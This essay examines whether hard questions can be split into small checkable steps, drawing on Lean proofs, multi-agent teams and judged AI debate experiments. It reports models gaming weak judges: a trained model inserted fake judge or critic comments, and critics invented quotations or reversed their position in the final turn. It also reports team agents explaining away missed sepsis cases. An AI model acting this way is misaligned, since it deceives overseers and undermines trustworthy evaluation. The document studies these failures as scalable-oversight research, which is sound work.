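With p at 99.9 per cent and no voting, the chance of a perfect million-move run is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Extra reliability takes little extra computation because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each call had to make many moves, the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, since two copies would rarely produce the same long sequence.

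Voting on each step can lower the error rate enough for decomposition trees to work even when they are much larger than the deeper ones Ought hoped to test on film reviews. This answers the worry that small errors in judging single steps would make large trees fail.

Voting only helps if the right answer is more popular than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Ought's participants made a more troublesome kind of mistake when a misleading quote led them to accept that a film was about high-school activists. Everyone who saw the quote lacked the same context, so collecting votes from more people like them would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

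The puzzle doesn't test whether hard questions have decomposition trees, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the steps and the strategy. They did this to separate a model's ability to follow a plan from its ability to think of one. They also acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle.

Another reason the Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide is that the next copy needs to know only the positions of the disks and the last move, even after half a million moves. Few intellectual tasks have such a compact record of progress. The auditor who suspects that a supplier made up its invoices could hand over notes halfway through the pile, but they would leave out much of what made the auditor suspicious.

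Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find. In a preliminary experiment, they had some agents propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and others vote on the proposals. The results were promising, but multiplication already has well-known decompositions, including one taught in school.

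### Letting the model choose the split

Recursive language models, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, come closer to the strong version of the hypothesis because the model itself decides what to delegate. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), the model uses code to explore a long document. It reads fragments, extracts information, starts new calls to answer subquestions and adds their results to what it has gathered.

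The division of work can be as strict as in Ought's experiments. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version in which each new call sees only its own working text and returns only its answer. A call may be unable to detect that it was given the wrong subquestion.

On OOLONG, a benchmark for questions about long texts, Zhang and colleagues' system still performed strongly at a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), while models that read everything in one pass got much worse. This is evidence that dividing the work helps when a text is too long for a model to handle well in one pass. Nobody had to design a separate decomposition for each question.

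A long document has an obvious first split, into parts that can be read separately, and the system's advantage comes from keeping each part short enough to read well. Other questions can be hard because they require a concept that none of the copies has, as in Ought's example about supersymmetry. Success on OOLONG is little evidence of whether copies with fresh, small contexts could learn enough physics to answer that question.

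Models also seem to work together best when one gives another a clearly defined task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Giving an agent a subquestion from a decomposition tree closely matches the first arrangement, but someone must already understand the problem well enough to write a clear subquestion.

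### Proofs that a computer can check

Some hard questions can be broken down completely into simple steps, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no mathematical insight, and the author can't skip steps that seem obvious.

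In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running one of the company's Claude models wrote the proof in 11 days. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, has no gaps marked for someone to fill in later.

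For proofs checked in Lean, the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis clearly holds, because a decomposition tree exists and a very limited judge can check every part of it. Debate would save the judge from checking most of the tree, but Lean is fast enough to check all of it. A false step anywhere makes the proof fail the check, so nobody has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

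Andrew Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, so the Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each of his pages. Much of the extra length comes from older mathematics that Wiles could cite but the agents had to write out. One objection to doubly-efficient debate was that an argument in human-checkable steps might be too long for an AI system to produce. For this theorem, the agents were able to write the much longer proof, using about six billion tokens of output.

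People had already found the main steps. The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof, and the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which parts to prioritise. Breaking each published step into much smaller ones was still a considerable achievement, but it is easier than finding the outline, as the history of the theorem shows. In 1908, a prize for a proof attracted 621 incorrect attempts within a year. A patient mathematician of the time could have followed a correct proof with enough background reading, so the tree already existed in the sense of the weak version, but nobody found it until the 1990s.

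At first the agents had trouble dividing the work, and they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after they switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the group behind it, describes the platform's central idea as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could see which theorems depended on which, search for results that others had proved, and choose what to attempt next.

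Ought's experiments used isolated workspaces, but these agents shared a map of the whole project while they produced the proof. Only the checking was strictly isolated, because Lean could verify each theorem without information about its role in the project. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence for factored evaluation than for factored generation.

Anthropic soon reproduced the proof without the special platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that did this using general tools. These agents also shared a database, so each could still draw on the others' work.

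### Errors in the enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by roughly 100 mathematicians. No one could easily check all of it alone, and readers had to trust other specialists for most of the parts. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version of the proof, which is 43.1 million lines long. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce it.

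People supplied much of the decomposition here too. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* shows the initial blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents, a map of milestones and theorems with their source papers.

The published arguments contained many small mistakes, such as errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more serious and that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton and colleagues proved the theorem a different way.

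This is encouraging for the idea that checking small steps can uncover errors that experts miss. It gives less reason for confidence in human judges, because specialists had the time and training to examine these arguments and a faulty one still made it into the literature. Lean is close to the unerring judge of single steps that the weak version requires, but debate on most other subjects would have to rely on people or on models that imitate their judgement.

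In another project, AI does more of the organising. According to a Chinese news report, Han (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, the FormaTheoria system starts from the original papers and works out itself which results depend on which. By August 2026, it had proved four key theorems on the way to the classification. The last of these rests on a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, whose longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. When the system finds something doubtful, it stops and refers it to a person.

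Two debaters could need 458 rounds to follow that chain one level at a time, but halving it each round would take nine. Every intermediate theorem has an exact statement, so a debater could describe the halfway point without losing information.

AI systems have also begun to find trees that people had not. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, since Wiles had already proved the theorem. But Anthropic contrasts that work with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

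That supports Rohin Shah's case for debate, which depends on AI debaters being able to find a tree even when people can't. Mathematics is a favourable setting for learning this, because a system can check its own attempts and discard the failures. An AI system breaking down the question about the supplier's invoices would have no equivalent of Lean to check whether each step was sound.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

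Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a programmer writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by comparing its statement with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to inspect in any case, because it involves only powers and sums of whole numbers. The classification is harder to inspect because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and readers have to trust that the Lean definitions describe the right groups.

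Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to read claims that Lean has checked a proof. It warns that Lean has had a bug that could make it accept false proofs, and that AI systems sometimes try to pass a test without doing the intended work. Lean code still provides important evidence, but readers should test AI-written code before relying on it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count of how often the code and the paper differ. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who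 saw only that Lean had accepted it could easily have assumed so.

For questions outside mathematics, this translation could take most of the effort. For example, "Did the supplier make up these invoices?" has no agreed formal version. Even if a computer checked every count, a person would still have to judge whether the counts are evidence of fraud, which is close to the original question.

### Who checks the whole

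Dividing a task can also affect how carefully anyone looks for mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case would be fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000.

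No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. The budget allowed treatment for at most 14 people, so even a perfect program would leave half the sepsis cases untreated.

Each team had a project manager, who split the program into eight parts, and eight coders, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 points for the two weaker models.

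Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Teams that noticed were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts, and sometimes they left the problem to someone else or explained it away. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

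Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This suggests that the behaviour accounts for most of the gap, but the adjustment can't prove that it caused the difference. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run.

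In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models but only 3 with Mythos Preview. This time, checking and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but may not apply more widely.

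The researchers tried adding a group chat, having coders review each other's parts, giving the work to separate reviewers, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap. The best remedy combined a document that set out the safety requirements with a lead agent that was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it.

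The study is only partly about catching errors, since a team that missed more patients but kept costs down might have followed one of its two instructions fairly well. The safety document, for example, improved scores without making teams test the program or notice harm more often. It seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The results still expose a risk in factored evaluation, where each judge answers a narrow question and nobody is assigned to check whether the whole argument makes sense. Debate gives that job to the opponent. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had no opponent, so their study doesn't show how well debate would work, but the failure of ordinary reviewers suggests that telling an agent to look for problems may not be enough.

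## What experiments with judged debates show about the assumption

A judge may fail to answer a question because they lack information or because they lack skill. If the judge has never seen a supplier's invoices, a debater can supply the missing information by pointing to the right invoice. But a judge who has read all 1,024 invoices and still can't tell whether the supplier made them up lacks skill, and to help, a debater has to break the question into steps the judge can follow.

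Debate relies on the factored cognition hypothesis mainly when the judge lacks skill. Most of the early experiments used judges who lacked information.

### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Writers who had read a story argued for the right answer or a wrong one in at most 500 characters, and picked up to three short quotations as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could look at the story, but it was far too long to read in that time.

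Judges did worst with only the story and best with the story and the quotations. They needed help finding the relevant passages, and the quotations provided it. Adding the arguments, where any breaking down of the question would have happened, brought no clear improvement.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so the same team added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges now had five minutes for each decision. They chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time with quotations alone and 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and replies as well, a difference that was not statistically significant.

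Two later studies hid the story from the judge completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue for opposing answers and reveal short quotations from the story. Their baseline was consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

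Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models as debaters. After these debates, human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and weaker models acting as judges did so 76 per cent of the time. Without the story or a debate, the humans scored 60 per cent and the models 48 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. This was encouraging because training by debate would also make debaters more persuasive.

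These studies are now dated, and some of their baselines were weak. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one AI judge sided with the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so almost any opponent would have improved its decisions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes follow-up work with a better judge, in which training the debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, again on stories hidden from the judge.

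### Why quotations make debate easier

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge could see which quotations had been checked against the story. A verified quotation is a leaf of a decomposition tree, because the judge can accept that the story contains those words without trusting either debater. Nobody has to invent a subquestion to reach the leaf, since the passage is already in the story. Many answers rest directly on two or three such passages, so the tree is only one or two levels deep.

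One of Parrish and colleagues' questions was about an alien ship that captures some people. The right answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong one was that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The honest writer quoted the ship pleading with a passenger not to get hurt, and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A quotation can't prove that something is absent from a story, but in a debate, an opponent who knew of a passage mentioning bounty hunters would quote it. If the opponent quotes none, the judge can reasonably believe the claim.

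This difficulty defeated some of Ought's judges of film reviews, who had no opponent to tell them what a quotation left out. The hidden-story debates are therefore good evidence that an opponent can supply missing context, but they don't show that a long chain of reasoning can be split up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from checking it better.

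Letting a judge check some facts can even make it judge worse. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026), a forum post, describes debates about three fictional continents. Each of the 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy, required combining several facts. Only the debaters could read the description of the continent. The judge could ask another model a few factual questions, which it answered with "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

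The dishonest debater won 6 of 318 debates when no questions were allowed, 30 with two questions and 17 with five. With a smaller judge, it also won more often with two questions (26 per cent of the time) than with none (19 per cent).

Sometimes the judge asked about a true statement and got a misleading answer. For example, it asked whether one side had paid a penalty "without dispute" and was told "no", although the text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute. In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The first mistake may be a fault of the set-up, but the second is a problem for any debate that ends with the judge checking one fact, because the judge also has to understand what the fact implies about the original question. In a sound decomposition tree, the steps above the leaf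 establish that implication, but these debates had no such steps.

### Questions where nothing is hidden

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, compared tasks that hid a text from the judge with tasks in which the judge saw the same problem as the debaters but was a weaker model. The second group covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when consultants had to argue for an assigned answer. Compared with asking the judge directly, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a hidden text, and the other results were mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises the finding as no significant advantage for debate when the judge and debaters have the same information.

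This result does not show that debate needs more than a decomposition tree, even though mathematics and code break down unusually well, because the rules did not require anyone to use one. The debaters made speeches, and the judge read the whole exchange. Human debates at the time worked in much the same way. In its 2023 progress update, Anthropic described debates with "no explicit tree structure", in which the judge did not have to focus on one point of disagreement. It expected this to make the method less brittle, but also to mean that some questions would take a great deal of work to resolve and others might be impossible.

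Results with newer models were also poor at first. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. The judge did at least as well as with either method when shown only the debaters' answers, without their arguments. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to accept whatever sounded plausible.

Three months later, Elasky and colleagues got better results with a different protocol. One model proposes a solution, a second model (the critic) says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge saw both the problem and the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect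 solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
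| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes were not significant. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge stopped checking and repeated what the critic said. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from general differences in ability.

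In the successful pairs, the critic mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. A critic can expose a faulty program with a single input that produces the wrong output, and the judge can trace that input without understanding the rest of the program. Such an input is a defeater in Demski's sense. Relying on defeaters requires less than the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis, since nobody has to break down an argument that a correct program works on every input.

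Later speeches added no measurable benefit, so the whole benefit came from one criticism. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about these experiments, objected that the game was not really adversarial because the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. Elasky and Nakasako accepted the point. Their result is better evidence about how useful criticism is than about how well a judge can resist a debater trying to mislead.

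### Claims about science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, who had no relevant expertise, chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

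With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. In another experiment, the researchers combined the votes of several judges for each debate, giving some votes more weight than others, and accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The gain from a single debate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges as a group began below the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing would give. About half of them were meant to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer would have moved accuracy towards 50 per cent, and the judges ended only a little above that. When the final question was about a related subtopic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

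Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study seem to have mainly lacked facts rather than skill, even though the debaters had no private text. For example, a person who doesn't know whether supersonic airliners ever flew is mainly missing a fact. One example in the study depends on whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who can't look that up can't check the final subquestion, so success depends on which debater's story is more coherent. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh testimony more than whether a question can be broken into smaller ones.

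### Training the debaters

A debater trained against a judge can learn the judge's weaknesses. In August, a Google DeepMind team published the most thorough test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model rewards another's answers.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, a second copy of the trained model first wrote a short criticism, and it earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge had no access to the correct answers during training.

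The baseline model soon learned to win over the judge with tricks, inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90 per cent of the time once training was 30 per cent complete. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

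The gain in peak accuracy was small, but it lasted, which matters more because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on questions with no known answers. But debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time.

Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to a decomposition, without a critic. They asked the model to write its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked below the baseline's and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. This is weak evidence against the factored cognition hypothesis, because the model was choosing steps to please the judge and no opponent pointed out bad ones. But it suggests that dividing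 an answer into small pieces doesn't protect the judge by itself.

The rules also differed from those in Shah's proof, where an honest debater wins by leading the judge to one false step. In this experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was faulty, so a judge who found a false step might still have had to solve the problem.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the other side of misreading the question. Letting the first debater reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with one round of criticism, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

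*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics learned similar behaviour on easier mathematics problems. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then called it wrong in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solutions kept improving anyway, apparently because correct ones were still the most likely to be accepted. Wells and colleagues hope that debates can break a question down into claims a person can judge, but their rules didn't require debaters to narrow the dispute.

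Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) approximated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. On some programming problems, selecting the most persuasive solutions lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. A reply to the critic helped further on code and visual puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, even though these divide into checkable steps better than almost anything else. This result may not hold more widely, because there were only 28 questions and the judge had to answer without reasoning first. But it again suggests that a checkable tree helps debate little if the debaters don't lead the judge through it.

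### A debate that narrows to one claim

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to follow a tree of subclaims. They used prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims. Both debaters began as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which is very small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, and larger models judged the final subclaims.

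Training barely worked. The estimator was right about 60 per cent of the time and didn't clearly improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim properly, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, even though it had access to the story. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better.

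Guan and Hou conclude that rewarding honesty in theory doesn't mean that ordinary training will produce it. That may be true, but their models were very small, which could also explain the result. They describe two baselines, a single model and an older form of recursive debate, but don't report how accurate either was. The models failed to write usable subclaims for questions that people can answer by reading the story. This is evidence that such models have difficulty finding a tree of subclaims, but only weak evidence that no such tree exists.

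### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would use the same questions with and without a known decomposition, and place the same limits on the judge. The judge would have all the necessary information, so a debater couldn't win just by pointing to a hidden passage.

Questions about what a computer program will output would be a good start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the record of any such computation forms a natural tree, which debaters can follow by repeatedly halving the record, as with the invoices. The judge would see the program and its input but would not have time to run it by hand.

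In one group, the debaters would follow the tree and the judge would decide the last disputed step. In another, they would argue freely about the output, and the judge would have the same time and read the same number of words. Two more groups would judge without a debate, one with the tree and one without, because the tree might help a judge even if nobody argued. If debate improved accuracy much more with the tree than without it, the tree would be an important part of why debate helped. If debate helped just as much without the tree, the debaters might be winning with defeaters or finding a tree of their own.

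The researchers would first need a tree that fits Li and colleagues' definition. The honest debater should be able to answer every subquestion when asked separately, because otherwise a loss might only show that the debater didn't know enough. The dishonest debater would need to practice against the judge beforehand, since an untrained model may lie badly. For questions beyond computer programs, researchers could use material like *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions in which the errors are already marked.

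That experiment would show whether a known tree helps, but not whether debate can work when no tree exists. To test that, researchers would need a second set of questions that experts can't break down but that have reliable answers. Judges working alone should do equally badly on both sets. The auditor's suspicion would qualify if the supplier later confessed. Before including a question in the second set, the researchers should give strong AI systems a serious chance to find a tree for it.

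No published experiment appears to have made either comparison. Guan and Hou trained debaters to follow a tree but reported no results for free debate on the same questions. Kenton and colleagues compared numbered steps with ordinary solutions, but only without an opponent.

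## How well people and organisations divide intellectual work

Companies have divided intellectual work among employees for far longer than AI researchers have, and they lose money when they do it badly. If most hard problems broke down into pieces that people could handle separately, companies should have worked out how to do it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that their record is strong evidence against factored cognition as a basis for safe AI.

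Wentworth described his post as an uncharitable rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder. When a commenter complained that rants take a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position, he agreed but thought it was still worth posting his intuitions so that people could argue with them. Rohin Shah and others disputed them in replies that are as useful as the post.

### The business owner and the lawyer

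In Wentworth's main example, a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should do but knows little law, while the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert on contracts would usually write a much better one than the pair could. He had seen a similar pattern in technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working with an engineer.

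People have faced this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, but Wentworth sees no good general solution. He was responding to a proposal for "sandwiching" experiments, in which a person without specialist knowledge works with a knowledgeable AI model and tries to match a human expert. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher who proposed them, thought the outcome was uncertain, but Wentworth thought the experience of owners and lawyers already showed what would happen.

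He gives no measurements, and matching someone with both skills is a demanding standard. The owner and the lawyer can do worse than such a person and still write a better contract than either would alone. One cycle of amplification needs only that smaller gain, but the gains would have to continue for many cycles before the assistant could answer very hard questions.

Wentworth accepts that many problems divide well. Production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products depend on this, and he is more hopeful about mathematics, where AI agents have since divided up some enormous proofs. He objects to plans that depend on dividing everything. Making AI safe involves many subproblems, and he thinks such a plan fails if there is even one that people can't divide without missing something crucial. If there were 100 subproblems, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of dividing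 well, the chance that all of them would divide well is about 37 per cent.

This reasoning assumes there is no other way to deal with the subproblem that can't be divided. A company can give it to one good engineer for a year, but nobody in the HCH tree works for more than a few minutes. The argument is therefore much stronger against HCH than against methods that let one person or AI system work on a problem for as long as it takes.

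Wentworth also relied on Ought's relay experiment. He guessed that turns lasted five minutes, but they lasted ten. A participant had told him that progress mostly didn't build up, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this account basically matched Ought's report, but the account leaves out successes such as Prize Strings, where progress did build up.

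Shah expected the poor results. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, if the players solved it at all. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone, much as Wentworth's informant described. He would have been considerably more optimistic with 30-minute turns. Someone who expected this result and was still hopeful about amplification has little reason to become less hopeful because of it.

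### What the size of companies shows

One commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't. The commenter said that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when it is sold or goes public rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and almost all those worth more than $100 million have over 100 people.

Wentworth replied that success tends to cause hiring, rather than the other way round. By his recollection, Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people working for a month put in 100 times as many hours as one person, so they should get more done. Factored cognition instead requires the group to succeed even though no member does a large part of the work.

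Another commenter guessed from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people would produce about ten times as much as one. The estimate is very rough, and the commenter called it "crackpot". If it is right, large teams produce much less than they would if work divided perfectly, but the gain would still be useful to anyone who could copy workers cheaply.

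The commenter who had raised the Y Combinator figures then noted that companies presumably hire more people when they have work that can be divided, which makes large companies a biased sample. Their existence shows that some valuable work divides well, which Wentworth never denied, but not how much of the work people need done can be divided well. Failed projects are a biased sample too, because people remember them and complain about them. Neither side's examples give a reliable estimate of how often hard problems can be divided.

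### When the laser isn't the problem

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, found it difficult to divide the work of designing complex devices. He agreed that ten people could design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they had to explain things to each other constantly, until each understood much of what the others were doing. Replacing them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would have made the project collapse.

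In his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the device's users needed. He wasn't especially good at all of these tasks. But the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with the chip might disappear once someone realised the users didn't quite need what the team had assumed.

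A project manager might give a laser specialist the subquestion "How can we make this laser more stable?" The specialist may find the best possible answer, at great expense, without learning that a different algorithm would tolerate the existing laser. Every answer in the tree of subquestions could be correct and the design would still be poor. A manager who asked "Would it be cheaper to stabilise the laser or to change the algorithm?" would avoid the mistake, but thinking of that question requires some knowledge of both lasers and algorithms.

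Byrnes concludes that this kind of design is very hard unless one person holds most of the relevant knowledge, a claim often made about expert insight too. His account is one engineer's experience, and other kinds of engineering may have cleaner boundaries between parts. It is still informative because he identifies how the division fails. The team has to choose the boundaries between subproblems before anyone knows which facts about one subproblem will matter to another.

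### Would copies of one person do better?

Shah thought that real bureaucracies were a poor guide to what copies of one AI system could do. He gave several reasons:

- People in a typical bureaucracy often don't share the goals it is supposed to pursue.
- Working out a sophisticated procedure and teaching it to everyone costs more as a human organisation grows. With copies of one model, developers have to do it only once.
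- If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 members, which is about 10^30. An organisation of that size could use strategies that no human one could.
- Outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore.

Wentworth accepted the second reason and said that if so much depended on better procedures, researchers should be testing them on people. The third didn't impress him, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size would help only if a small team of copies of one person already did better than that person alone. He expected a team of his own copies, given time to practise a procedure, to do much better than he would alone. Wentworth thought the same of a small team of copies of himself. He expected a larger group to do basically fine, but mainly because it wouldn't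 end up using very many of its members.

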